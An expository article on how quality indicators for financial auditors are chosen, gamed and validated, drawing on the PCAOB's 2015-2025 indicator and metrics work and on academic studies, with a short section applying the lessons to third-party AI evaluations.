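# Quality indicators for independent evaluators: how they are chosen, how they are gamed, and their use for AI evaluations

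## Why the quality of an independent evaluation is hard to see

Quality indicators are measurable quantities used to judge a service whose quality nobody can observe directly. They matter most where one organisation examines another and outsiders have to trust the result, as when accountants audit companies or specialist firms test AI systems. The reader of an audit report can rarely tell how well the auditor worked, so regulators and buyers look at things they can count, such as how many hours of training the auditor's staff received or how often its clients later had to correct their accounts.

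### The three parties to an audit

A company that sells shares to the public publishes financial statements each year. Its managers may have reasons to make the figures look better than they are, so an outside accounting firm audits them. The auditor works out where the statements are most likely to be wrong, tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and questions the managers' estimates. It then signs a report giving its opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects, meaning free of errors large enough to matter to an investor. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty.

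In a financial audit, the auditor is the evaluator, and the company is the evaluated party and pays for the audit. The relying party is anyone who acts on the report, such as a shareholder, a lender or a regulator. For companies listed on a US exchange, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, and shareholders usually vote to ratify the choice. Prospective investors who rely on the report have no part in this process.

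The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates company auditors in the US. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Act put the Board in charge of overseeing the audits of public companies and of securities brokers and dealers. Audit firms register with the Board, follow its standards and open completed audits to its inspectors. The Act required yearly inspections for firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies. The PCAOB's consultation paper *Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015) reports that nine US-based firms were that large in 2014.

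In that paper the PCAOB said that the auditor's report is the only output of an audit that outsiders can observe, and that it is too standardised to distinguish one auditor from another. Suppose one firm sends experienced people who spend weeks on the company's riskiest estimate, while another lets a junior copy last year's file. If neither finds anything wrong, both issue nearly the same report. The Board's inspectors, who review the audit files, found that some teams did excellent work and others fell short in important respects. Investors cannot see these differences, so they have trouble rewarding better audits.

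### Audits as credence goods

Economists call a service like independent evaluation a credence good, because the buyer may not learn its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, adding it to an older classification of goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* illustrates the older classes with petrol, whose properties everyone knows; clothes, which a buyer inspects in the shop; and wine, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it.

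Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) considers a driver whose engine needs only an adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs again, and the driver cannot tell that a cheaper job would have been enough. The mechanic can also do too little, or bill for work he never did. To measure how often experts cheat in these ways, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment anyway. An ordinary patient would have had little reason to doubt that advice.

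The quality of an audit is harder to judge than that of a car repair. A driver notices when the car breaks down again, but a misstatement that the auditor missed may not come to light for years. Even a scandal does not show how good the audit was, because a competent team can miss a well-hidden fraud. A driver also suffers the consequences of paying for too little work, whereas a company saves money on a thin audit and most of the risk falls on the investors who rely on the report.

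Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the common advice that drivers should ask their mechanic for the old part back. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and a knowledgeable customer can see whether it was broken. The closest equivalent in auditing is the file of working papers, where the audit team records what it tested and concluded. Investors don't get that file, but PCAOB inspectors do for the audits they select. According to Aobdia, who studies these inspections, a team of former auditors spends about a week on each audit, reading the papers and questioning the people who did the work.

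Audit fees are also consistent with audits being a credence good. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of the four largest audit firms' US business, reports that clients pay more for an audit partner who specialises in their industry, even when the audit is simple. But specialists' clients had fewer restatements (corrections of accounts already published) only where the audit was difficult. Auditors are not necessarily fooling their clients, because a company that cannot judge beforehand whether its audit will be difficult may sensibly pay for a specialist just in case. The premium was higher in industries with more difficult audits, which fits this explanation. Even if companies pay for this reason, the fee is a poor guide to the quality of the audit they received.

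### Discovering a breach and reporting it

What would a good audit be, if one could see it? Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name two definitions as the most cited. The older comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

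audit quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports it, once discovered)

The chance that an auditor finds a breach depends mainly on its competence and effort. The chance that it reports a breach it has found depends on its independence, since reporting may upset the client that pays the fee. Take an auditor with an 80 per cent chance of finding a breach and a 50 per cent chance of reporting what it finds. Its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so six in ten breaches go unreported. Finding every breach would raise its quality only to 0.5, while reporting every breach it found would raise it to 0.8. A less skilled auditor that finds only 40 per cent of breaches but reports every one it finds also scores 0.4, and an outsider could not tell the two auditors apart.

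"Report" here covers more than disclosing an error to the public. A 2003 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which the PCAOB cites, said that a good auditor who finds a material error gets the company to correct the accounts, modifies its opinion, or if necessary resigns and gives the reasons. Presumably the error is usually corrected before publication. The public then sees an ordinary clean report, the same as a careless auditor would have signed without finding the error.

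DeAngelo's definition depends on what the market believes, and the market has to base its belief on something visible. She proposed the size of the audit firm. The other much-cited definition, by Mark DeFond and Jieying Zhang in 2014, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting is good. Aobdia instead calls an audit good if the auditor did enough work, under the relevant standards, to support its opinion. The choice of definition affects which indicators are suitable. A careless auditor with honest clients will approve few bad accounts, but its audits are still poor by Aobdia's definition.

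### Structure, process and outcome

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) divides the possible measures of quality into structure, process and outcome.

Structure covers the setting and the resources, such as staff qualifications, equipment and organisation. An audit firm's training hours per professional would be a structural measure. A buyer can know the figure before the audit begins, and it costs little to collect. But it indicates quality only if good resources lead to good work. In the studies that Donabedian reviewed, doctors' training was somewhat related to the quality of their care, though in a complicated way. Having X-ray equipment in the office was unrelated to quality, as was a hospital's accreditation on its own in New York City.

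Process measures describe what practitioners did. Examples are the share of audit hours a team spends on the areas of highest risk and the result of an inspection of its working papers. These measure the work more directly, but they require agreement on what good work looks like, and they usually depend on records. Donabedian asked whether an assessor who reads a patient's chart is rating the care or the chart, and the same question applies to an inspector reading an audit file. Records can also be badly wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported a particular abnormality of the womb in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from one operation, while the reviewer put the true rate between 5 and 8 per cent.

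Outcomes are the results of the work, such as recovery and survival in medicine or the accuracy of the published accounts in auditing. Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of quality, and few people would dispute that an audit that let false accounts through had failed. Audit outcomes are usually measured by restatements, but a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error, and it may come years after the audit, too late for the investor who relied on the report. It also does not show where the audit went wrong.

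Material breaches are also rare, so a year of outcomes can fail to show which of two auditors is better, even when one is twice as good. In an invented example, two auditors each examine 100 companies, and five of each auditor's companies have a material breach. An auditor with a quality of 0.4 lets three breaches through on average, and one with a quality of 0.8 lets one through. Even if every missed breach later came to light, the better auditor would have at least as many failures as the worse one in about 14 per cent of such comparisons, by chance alone.

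People who want an early warning use structure, such as training, and process, such as careful work, and accept that both are indirect evidence of quality. Donabedian pointed out that each extra step in the chain from training to careful work to correct accounts weakens the inference, unless someone has tested that step separately.

Different kinds of measure can also lead to different conclusions about the same profession. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) looked at rates of material restatement in US public markets and concluded that audit quality seemed to have reached historically high levels. A decade earlier, the PCAOB had called audit quality uneven, based on its inspections. Audits may have improved in between. Much of the deficient work may also have been on accounts that happened to be right, in which case both conclusions could be true at the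 same time.

### Indicators, standards, ratings and targets

An indicator describes a firm without judging it. For example, an audit firm's staff might average 30 hours of training a year. A standard prescribes how to do the work. One PCAOB standard, for instance, requires auditors to tell the audit committee which significant risks they have identified. A rating is a judgement based on weighing the evidence, such as the numerical score that the UK's Financial Reporting Council included in its inspection reports.

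The 30 hours become a target when someone attaches a consequence to them, such as a bonus, a fine, a place in a ranking or a minimum that firms must meet to win work. The firm then has a reason to raise the number in the easiest way, perhaps by counting a lunchtime video as training. Raising an indicator without raising the quality behind it is called gaming, and the tendency of measures to fail under this kind of pressure is usually called Goodhart's law. The PCAOB wanted its proposed indicators to prompt questions from audit committees, and wrote that they were neither benchmarks nor formulas for determining the quality of an audit. When its staff chose the candidate indicators, they also considered the risk that firms would "manage to measure".

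A useful indicator must be both valid and reliable. It is valid to the degree that it measures the quality it is supposed to represent, and reliable to the degree that repeated measurements of the same thing give the same value. Training hours are probably quite reliable, since two clerks working from the same records should get the same total, but their validity is open to doubt. An experienced auditor's overall impression of a file might be more valid but less reliable, because a second expert could well disagree.

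Donabedian's review gives an idea of how much experts disagree. In one study, two judges sorted cases of hospital care into two classes and initially agreed on 78 per cent of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges tossing coins would agree half the time. Agreement rose to 92 per cent after the judges went over their differences. In another study, one assessor regularly gave lower marks than the other, but both would have put the hospitals in the same order, so their marks could be used to rank hospitals but not to decide safely whether any one of them was good enough.

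Detailed criteria are the obvious remedy for disagreement, but they may have a drawback. The team that reported the 78 per cent figure objected that rigid criteria treat different situations alike and leave the expert no room for the unusual case. Donabedian thought that greater reliability might indeed reduce validity, but noted that nobody had yet tested this by comparing strict and loose criteria on the same records.

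### The same problem in AI evaluation

A third-party AI evaluation is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation other than the developer. Those who rely on it, including customers, insurers and governments, are in much the same position as the investor with the audit report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such assessments use only public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, so a reader may not know whether a bad finding was softened or withheld. Shea Brown, the founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Financial auditors have settled accounting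 rules to test against, but Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with the client every time what "good" means for the system in question. Brundage and colleagues want safeguards against the gaming of audit criteria, and they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. Anyone who produces those assessments will need quality indicators for AI audits that are hard to game.

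## How regulators drew up short lists of audit indicators

The PCAOB worked on indicators for financial audits for more than sixteen years, with a long pause near the start. An advisory committee to the US Treasury proposed the idea in 2008. The PCAOB published 28 candidate indicators in 2015, adopted a rule with eight measures in November 2024, and withdrew it less than three months later. It explained in its documents why it kept some measures and dropped others, so the documents are a useful starting point for anyone choosing indicators for another kind of evaluator.

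### From a recommendation to 28 candidates

The Treasury committee wanted to know whether audit firms compete on quality, but it could not tell because too little information about individual firms was public. It recommended that the PCAOB find out whether key indicators of audit quality were feasible and whether firms could be required to publish them. The committee thought publication might also help smaller audit firms compete with the largest ones.

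Within weeks the Board discussed the idea with its Standing Advisory Group, a panel of outside advisers, but then put the project aside until late 2012. In May 2013 its staff showed the advisers about 40 possible indicators. Their small-group discussions produced many more, and the list grew to about 70 before the staff cut it down. In October 2013 a working group of the Board's Investor Advisory Group proposed 27 indicators of its own and asked for measures of the actual audit that would help investors look ahead. The Board's final list of 28 included 17 of these.

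Experienced auditors from the PCAOB's research, inspection and standard-setting offices narrowed the list. They drew on the inspectors' work on "root causes", the reasons some audits go well and others badly, but the PCAOB admitted that its choices were "to some extent intuitive" at that stage.

The 28 indicators fall into three groups:

- Audit professionals (12 indicators): the workload, experience, turnover and training of the staff, and where they spend their hours.
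- Audit process (8 indicators): the firm's leadership, pay incentives, independence from clients, investment, and internal and external inspection results.
- Audit results (8 indicators): restatements, fraud, missed warnings about a client's controls or solvency, a survey of audit committee members, and litigation.

These groups loosely resemble Donabedian's structure, process and outcome. Pay incentives and investment are features of the organisation, which Donabedian would have called structure. The hours a team spends on risky areas describe the work itself, yet the Board put them under professionals.

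Most of the results data was already public, but the data for 19 of the 28 indicators could come only from the audit firms or, in one case, from a survey of their staff. The Board put at least as much weight on these less visible measures as on results.

### How the calculations work

For most indicators the PCAOB suggested one calculation for a single audit, which auditors call an engagement, and another for the whole firm. Staffing leverage, the first on the list, compares the time of senior people with the volume of work they supervise:

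staffing leverage = partners' chargeable hours ÷ chargeable hours of the rest of the team

Chargeable hours are the hours that staff record as work for clients. If the partners put 200 hours into an audit that takes 4,000 hours in total, the ratio is 200 ÷ 3,800, or one partner hour for every 19 hours worked by other staff. The lower the ratio, the less time the partners have to check their juniors' work.

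Partner workload includes a utilisation percentage, which is a partner's chargeable hours for all clients divided by the working hours in a year. For example, 1,600 chargeable hours out of 2,000 is 80 per cent. A high percentage may mean that the partner is too busy to concentrate on any one client. A low percentage is harder to interpret, because some partners have few clients while they help run the firm.

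The indicator for risk areas is the percentage of its hours that each grade of staff spends on the parts of the accounts where the team expects trouble. Suppose the team spends 1,000 of its 4,000 hours on those areas, but the partners spend only 20 of their 200. The figures are then 25 per cent for the team as a whole and 10 per cent for the partners, and an audit committee might well ask why the partners' share is lower.

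Another calculation tests whether a firm pays for good work. It is the share of partners with exceptional ratings for audit quality who received an above-average pay rise. If only four in ten did, the firm may be rewarding something else. The Board suggested this figure only for whole firms, because a single audit involves too few people for the result to be meaningful or anonymous.

One of the more informative indicators of audit results concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch accounting errors. It measures the share of clients with restated accounts that the auditor had not warned about a material weakness in their controls the year before. If 20 clients restated their accounts and the auditor had warned 8 of them, the figure is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. A companion indicator counts the weaknesses that the auditor reported when no error had come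 to light, which suggests that the auditor acted early.

Three of the 28 indicators had no calculation. The Board did not know how to test auditors' technical competence, how to measure their work on fraud, or whether the quality of a company's accounts is good enough evidence of the quality of its audit. It pointed out that a count of fraud cases might reflect how risky a firm's clients are rather than how well the firm works. Restatements have a similar problem, because a firm that accepts difficult clients will probably have more restatements.

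### The criteria, applied to training hours

The PCAOB named eleven criteria that its staff used to judge candidate indicators, but it did not publish how each indicator scored. Training hours are a good test case because they are easy to count. The basic measure is the hours of accounting, auditing and industry-specific training that audit staff receive in a year.

| Criterion | Meaning | Training hours |
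|---|---|---|
| Expected correlation with quality | Better audits should go with better values | Plausible, but an hour of poor training counts as much as an hour of good training |
| Usefulness | Somebody can act on the figure | Fair: a bank's audit committee can ask why its team has had no training in banking |
| Unintended consequences | Firms may respond in ways that do harm | Some risk: time in class is time away from the audit |
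| "Manage to measure" | Firms may work on the figure instead of the quality | High risk: hours are cheap to add |
| Scalability | The measure suits small and large firms | Good: small teams can report each person, large ones an average |
| Quantifiability | The subject can be put into numbers | Good |
| Availability of data | Somebody already has the figures | Good: firms keep records for staff licences |
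| Redundancy | Another indicator covers the same ground | Some overlap: the independence indicator also counts hours of independence training |
| Lag | The figure arrives too late to help | Good: a firm knows it before the audit starts |
| Precision | A change in the figure is a clear signal | Poor: hours may rise because of a new accounting rule or an intake of recruits |
| Insight into root causes | The figure helps to explain good or bad work | Fair: a lack of relevant training could explain an error |

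Training hours do well on the practical criteria but badly on those that concern meaning. Restatements, which matter but come late, are nearly the reverse. The PCAOB did not rank the eleven criteria by importance or set a minimum that a candidate had to reach, so convenient data could make up for a doubtful connection with quality.

That connection was also the hardest thing to judge. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release on Audit Quality Indicators* (2015), a Board member quoted a review of the research by Robert Knechel and colleagues, who saw little consensus on how to define audit quality, let alone measure it. In practice, "expected correlation" had to mean the correlation that experienced auditors expected.

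Health care has had a stricter procedure. The National Quality Forum, a US body that reviewed measures of medical quality for many years, first considered whether evidence showed that a measure addressed something important, and whether the measure was reliable and valid. It did not consider a measure further if it failed either test, even if the data were cheap to collect. Training hours would have had difficulty passing, because someone would have had to produce evidence that more hours lead to better audits. The PCAOB's eleven criteria do not include reliability, although precision is close to it and the Board did want consistent definitions.

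The Royal Statistical Society's 2005 report *Performance Indicators* deals more with procedure. It recommends that organisations write down an indicator's purpose and method in advance, try it out on a small scale, and publish the statistical uncertainty along with the figure. Publishing the uncertainty matters a great deal for small audit firms, because one restatement among 20 clients is a rate of 5 per cent and a second would double it. The PCAOB asked the public how to field-test its candidate indicators only after it had chosen them.

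### Prompts for questions

The PCAOB designed its indicators around three principles. The indicators should be quantitative wherever possible, because users would otherwise rely on subjective judgement. They should help users ask critical questions. They should also work as a "balanced portfolio", in which one indicator can correct the impression given by another.

Internal reviews show how the balancing might work. Large audit firms re-examine some of their own finished audits, and one of the indicators is the share in which they find a serious deficiency. A high share may mean that a firm's audits are poor or that it searches hard for its own mistakes. The Board's inspection results for the same firm help distinguish these cases. If the inspectors find many deficiencies where the firm found few, its own reviews are probably weak.

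Several indicators have no general benchmark because whether a higher value is better depends on the audit. An auditor who has spent years with the same client knows the business well but may have become too trusting. A team with many new members is less likely to be too trusting but knows the business less well. Sending routine work to a central office may free senior staff for difficult judgements, or it may make the work harder to supervise.

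This is the main reason the Board refused to treat the indicators as benchmarks or formulas. It also ruled out using them as "safe harbors", so a firm under investigation could not offer good numbers as a defence. Two audits with comparable figures might still differ in quality. A good audit requires professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a client's managers say, but the Board did not think it could easily measure scepticism directly.

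But the Board also hoped that comparative figures would create a "market in quality", in which audit firms would win clients by doing better work. This aim fits badly with the Board's caution, because the indicators become targets once clients use them to choose firms, whatever the regulator calls them.

The PCAOB received 50 comment letters on the 2015 paper. Most supported the general idea, but commenters disagreed about who should see the figures. Investors wanted them published. Audit firms said that no standard set of indicators could show how good an audit was, and preferred voluntary reporting or a conversation with the audit committee. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy organisation with eight large audit firms on its governing board, had proposed its own approach in April 2014 and pilot-tested it. It considered audit committees the logical recipients. *SAG sages debate audit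 quality indicators*, from the Maryland accountants' association (MACPA), reports that the Board's advisers recommended starting with a handful of indicators.

### Eight metrics out of eleven proposals

Nearly nine years passed before the Board proposed a rule. Investors kept asking for one, and in January 2023 members of the Investor Advisory Group named eight indicators as the minimum. In April 2024 the Board proposed that audit firms publish figures in 11 areas. It renamed the indicators "firm and engagement metrics" because the older name might suggest that a set of numbers could measure audit quality completely.

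On 21 November 2024 the Board adopted eight areas, seven from the April proposal plus training hours. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) defines them as follows.

| Metric | What firms would have published | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and manager involvement | Hours of senior professionals relative to junior staff | Firm and audit |
| Workload | Average weekly hours of senior professionals in each quarter, on all their work | Firm and audit |
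| Training hours | Average hours a year for partners, managers and staff combined | Firm and audit |
| Experience | Senior professionals' average years at an accounting firm | Firm and audit |
| Industry experience | Senior professionals' average years in the relevant industries | Firm and audit |
| Retention | Continuity of senior professionals | Firm only |
| Allocation of hours | Percentage of hours before and after the client's year-end | Firm and audit |
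| Restatement history | Corrections over three years to accounts and internal-control reports that the firm had audited | Firm only |

The rule covered firms that audit at least one "accelerated filer" or "large accelerated filer", which are the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) categories for larger listed companies. These companies make up most of the US stock market's value.

In 2015 the Board suggested separate figures for the training hours of partners, managers and junior staff, but the final rule in 2024 combined them. If two senior people in a team of ten had 20 hours of training each and the eight juniors had 50 each, the average would be 44 hours, the same as for a team in which everybody had 44. Only separate figures would show that the first team's senior people, who make the hardest judgements, had the least training.

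The Board dropped four areas from the proposal. One covered audit teams' use of specialists, such as valuers, and of shared service centres, which do audit work for a network of firms. How much a team needs them depends on the client and on how the audit firm organises its work. Some commenters feared that readers would see a high number of service-centre hours as a sign of poor quality. Others pointed out that the definition left out centres that a single firm had set up for itself.

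The second was the share of partners' and managers' hours spent on significant risks and on the most difficult accounting policies and estimates. An investor group supported it because these are the most important parts of an audit. Several firms said they did not record their time this way. The list of risks can also change during an audit, and hours spent on a risky account may go to routine work. These are serious measurement problems, but the indicator was one of the few in the proposal that dealt directly with where experienced auditors put their effort.

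The other two concerned the link between quality ratings and pay, and the results of firms' internal monitoring. The Board said its changes overall were a response to concerns about the cost of collecting the data and about how sensitive and ambiguous the data were.

The eight indicators kept in the final rule mostly describe staff. Firms already had much of the data, because they record training for licences and report audit hours on an existing PCAOB form. Choosing them kept the cost down but moved the list away from what the investor advisers had asked for in 2023. Of the advisers' eight minimum indicators, only staffing leverage and the two on workload had a clear counterpart in the final rule. The other five covered risk areas, pay, internal reviews, PCAOB inspection results, and how fees and effort compared with the client's riskiness.

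### Investors and audit firms on disclosure

Investors argued that they must make decisions about auditors without evidence. One commenter observed that when shareholders refuse to ratify an auditor, they usually do so after a financial reporting failure. Metrics might let them judge the auditor beforehand. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told the PCAOB that auditors who do not want to be treated as a commodity and bought on price must give investors another basis for judging them.

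Many large audit firms already publish quality reports, but an investor group found them of little use for comparing firms. For example, the four largest firms all report staff turnover, but each defines it differently. Firms can also leave out unfavourable figures. The group said investors regard such reports as marketing.

Audit firms were more willing to publish averages for the whole firm than figures for individual audits. They said that a reader cannot interpret the figures for one audit without knowing the client, the risks, the team and the timetable. If partners account for a small share of the hours on an audit, they may have neglected it, or the client may have a very large number of simple transactions that juniors can check. An investor who guesses wrong may sell shares for no good reason. One commenter also feared that the figures would become benchmarks, putting audit committees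 under pressure to hire auditors whose figures fell within an accepted range, even when the committees were satisfied with their current auditors.

Many firms preferred to discuss the figures privately with the audit committee, which knows the company and can ask follow-up questions. The investor group replied that an audit committee depends largely on what the auditor tells it, and that auditors themselves regard asking people questions as the weakest form of audit evidence.

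The Board let firms add an optional comment of up to 1,000 characters to give context, twice the length it had first proposed. That is about a paragraph, enough to explain one odd figure but hardly a whole audit. The Board's better argument was that most users would look for outliers and trends. A workload far above that of similar teams is a fair reason to ask a question, even if the answer turns out to be innocent. But users need figures that all firms calculate in the same way to spot an outlier, and they cannot get those from private conversations with one auditor.

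Commenters had raised similar objections about useless or confusing information when the Board earlier required firms to name the partner in charge of each audit. In 2023 the Board's website recorded more than 333,000 searches of the resulting database. The searches are good evidence of interest, but they do not show that anybody chose a better auditor as a result. Survey answers have the same limitation. In a survey by a group connected with audit firms, between 30 and 50 per cent of investors called almost every proposed metric "extremely helpful".

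### The withdrawal

The audit profession opposed the rule again at the SEC, which had to approve it. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) wrote that the Board had not properly considered the comments it received, and warned of unintended consequences. It quoted Board member Christina Ho, who objected to new rules "in the middle of a historic transition to new SEC leadership".

On 14 January 2025 the SEC extended the comment period and gave itself until 11 March to decide. The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February, together with a second rule on what firms must report about themselves. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) gives no reason.

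The rule was withdrawn before any firm had filed metrics under it, since reporting would have begun with periods starting in October 2027. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence of whether the metrics would have worked. US audit firms can still decide which figures to publish and how to calculate them. To introduce a new requirement, the Board would have to submit a new filing and the SEC would have to approve it.

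### Singapore, the UK and other regimes

Regulators elsewhere have mostly been more cautious about publication. In 2022, Accountancy Europe, a federation of accountants' organisations, described initiatives in ten countries. Many of the figures were not public, and the main users were audit committees, regulators and professional bodies. South Africa's regulator asked the auditors of listed companies to send it their data, while Canada's ran a pilot to find out whether people found the indicators useful. The Swiss regulator had already published combined figures for the country's five largest audit firms.

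Singapore's Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority attached target values to its indicators. An audit committee can compare its auditor with these targets, which is simpler than collecting figures from rival firms. The disadvantage is that a single value has to suit every audit. An experienced team that needs little training could miss a target for training hours that a team of beginners easily meets. Target values also encourage the "manage to measure" problem that the PCAOB hoped to avoid.

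The UK's Financial Reporting Council chose to have audit firms publish firm-wide metrics without target values. It consulted on the idea in 2022 and announced that reporting would begin in June 2025. The scheme covers firms that audit at least 20 "public interest entities", which are broadly listed companies, banks and insurers. According to the PCAOB's description of the plan, each firm must publish ten metrics in five areas: performance monitoring and remediation, quality monitoring, resource planning and people management, information and communication, and governance and leadership. The British scheme thus includes monitoring, although the PCAOB had dropped its own metric on the subject. Firm-wide averages also avoid most of the dispute about the circumstances of individual audits, but a company's shareholders learn nothing from them about the team that audited its accounts.

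## Do the indicators track audit quality?

The PCAOB chose its indicators mainly on the judgement of experienced auditors. Researchers can test an indicator by checking whether it predicts a separate judgement of the same audits, such as whether inspectors found a serious deficiency. Suppose inspectors find serious deficiencies in 30 of 100 audits led by overworked partners and in 15 of 100 led by other partners. Workload then looks like a valid indicator, unless chance or some other difference between the two groups explains the gap.

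To deal with other differences, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a deficiency from several facts at once:

probability of a deficiency = f(indicator, client's size, client's debts, other facts about the client)

If the indicator still improves the prediction once the model includes the client's circumstances, it probably has something to do with the audit itself.

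### What is wrong with the yardsticks

Inspection findings are the most direct measure of audit quality. PCAOB inspectors can record a serious deficiency when they believe the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, even if the company's accounts were right. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* cites a survey in which partners of large firms said they could not predict which audits the inspectors would choose, which makes it hard for firms to take extra care only on those audits.

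Inspectors review only part of each audit, and the result is a pass or a fail, so a barely adequate audit counts the same as an excellent one. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits* examined a sample of deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls and found none indicating that the auditor had missed or failed to report an existing material weakness.

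Audit firms' reviews of their own work have a different flaw because teams can often anticipate them. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that the firm later reviewed, and that the extra effort made a good rating more likely. The ratings therefore probably overstate the quality of the firm's ordinary work.

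An error leads to a restatement only if somebody finds it, and Rajgopal and colleagues add that managers and auditors may have reasons to keep quiet about errors they find. A careless auditor with honest clients will also have few restatements.

Enforcement cases and lawsuits describe what the auditor allegedly did wrong, but they are rare and nearly always settle, so nobody establishes whether the allegations were true. Accusers also differ in how much they allege. In Rajgopal and colleagues' sample, plaintiffs' lawyers cited about 14.6 breaches of auditing standards per case, while the SEC cited 4.8.

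Doxey and colleagues contrast the low rate of restatements with an inspection deficiency rate of 46 per cent, which the PCAOB's chair called unacceptably high. An indicator could therefore easily predict one of these measures of audit quality and not the other.

### Measures that agree with inspectors

Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality* (2019) compared fifteen measures from academic research with two confidential sets of judgements, the PCAOB's inspections and the audit firms' internal reviews. Three measures were related to both sets: restatements, audit fees, and whether the client had narrowly avoided reporting a loss. Seven were related to only one set and five to neither.

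One measure of audit quality is how often an auditor's clients narrowly avoid reporting a loss. Managers care about reporting a profit, however small, and can sometimes reach one by adjusting an estimate or recording a sale early. In a survey of 401 finance chiefs that Aobdia cites, 40 per cent said they would book revenue this quarter instead of next to meet an earnings target, if the rules allowed either. A good auditor should catch the less defensible adjustments, so an unusual number of tiny profits among an auditor's clients is a reason to suspect weak audits.

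Checking fifteen measures against two yardsticks takes thirty tests, and at the usual 5 per cent level one or two of them would look significant by chance even if no measure were related to quality. Three measures passed both of their tests, which is very unlikely to happen by luck, so they deserve the most confidence. The seven that passed only one are less convincing, though their mixed results may reflect real differences between what inspectors and internal reviewers look for.

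An earlier version of the article, which used only the PCAOB's inspections, shows more clearly how strong the relationships are. It covered 3,997 inspected audits of accounts for 2003 to 2012, and inspectors had found a serious deficiency in 27 per cent of them. Aobdia estimated that a restatement raised the probability of a deficiency by 11 percentage points and a very small profit raised it by 7. He also tested discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting entries instead of cash and that the company's sales, equipment and profitability do not explain. An increase of one standard deviation in these accruals, which is fairly large, raised the probability by only 2 points.

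The eleven-point difference is of limited use to a reader. Companies restated their accounts after 15 per cent of the deficient audits and 10 per cent of the others, or about 160 of the 1,080 deficient audits and 290 of the remaining 2,920. A restatement therefore raises the estimated chance that an audit was deficient from 27 to about 36 per cent, so the audit probably still passed inspection. A reader who relied on restatements to find deficient audits would miss 85 per cent of them.

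Together, the publicly available measures explained only 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in inspection findings, depending on the statistical model. Their true relationship with audit quality could be stronger, because inspectors who look at only part of an audit will miss some of the bad work. Even so, the measures are not a sound basis for judging a single audit.

An auditor must issue a "going concern" opinion when a company may not survive the coming year. In Aobdia's sample, 9 per cent of the deficient audits had such an opinion, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. This went against earlier research, which had treated these opinions as a sign of an independent auditor because clients dislike them and some change auditors after receiving one. Aobdia suggests that auditors may do less work once the warning protects them from lawsuits. He acknowledges another possible explanation, that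 failing companies keep poor records and are harder to audit.

### Measures that agree with lawsuits

Rajgopal and colleagues measured audit quality by allegations against auditors. They read 141 SEC enforcement releases and the complaints in 153 class-action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed, and sorted the allegations into 45 types. The most common, failure to gather enough good evidence, appeared in 200 cases. Lack of independence from the client appeared in 122.

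They then tested how well 14 common measures predicted each of the six most frequent accusations. Their main sample had 344 cases in which somebody accused the auditor, each covering one company in one year. They compared these with 3,935 cases in which the SEC or investors accused the company's managers but not the auditor. This comparison is sensible because both groups faced allegations of misconduct, but only the first had an allegedly bad audit.

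Restatements predicted all six kinds of accusation, both alone and when tested with the other 13 measures. Total accruals predicted all six alone but only one in the combined test, so they added little to the other measures. Earning a larger share of the client's payments from auditing instead of other services, which may make the auditor more independent, and being the leading auditor of the client's industry in its city were each associated with fewer accusations of five of the six kinds.

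The results for restatements may be partly circular, because lawyers and the SEC look for signs of accounting errors when they decide whom to investigate, and a restatement is an obvious one. The comparison group reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a restatement may also persuade a lawyer to add the auditor to a case against the managers. Aobdia also found a relationship with restatements, which is reassuring because inspectors choose their audits differently and most restatements have nothing to do with an inspection.

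The two studies disagree about very small profits. Aobdia found that they were associated with more deficiencies, while Rajgopal and colleagues found that all six accusations against auditors were less common at companies with small profits. Some of the disagreement may arise because Aobdia counted only companies that had made a profit and the two comparison groups were quite different. An indicator validated against one measure of quality therefore needs to be tested again before anyone uses it for another purpose.

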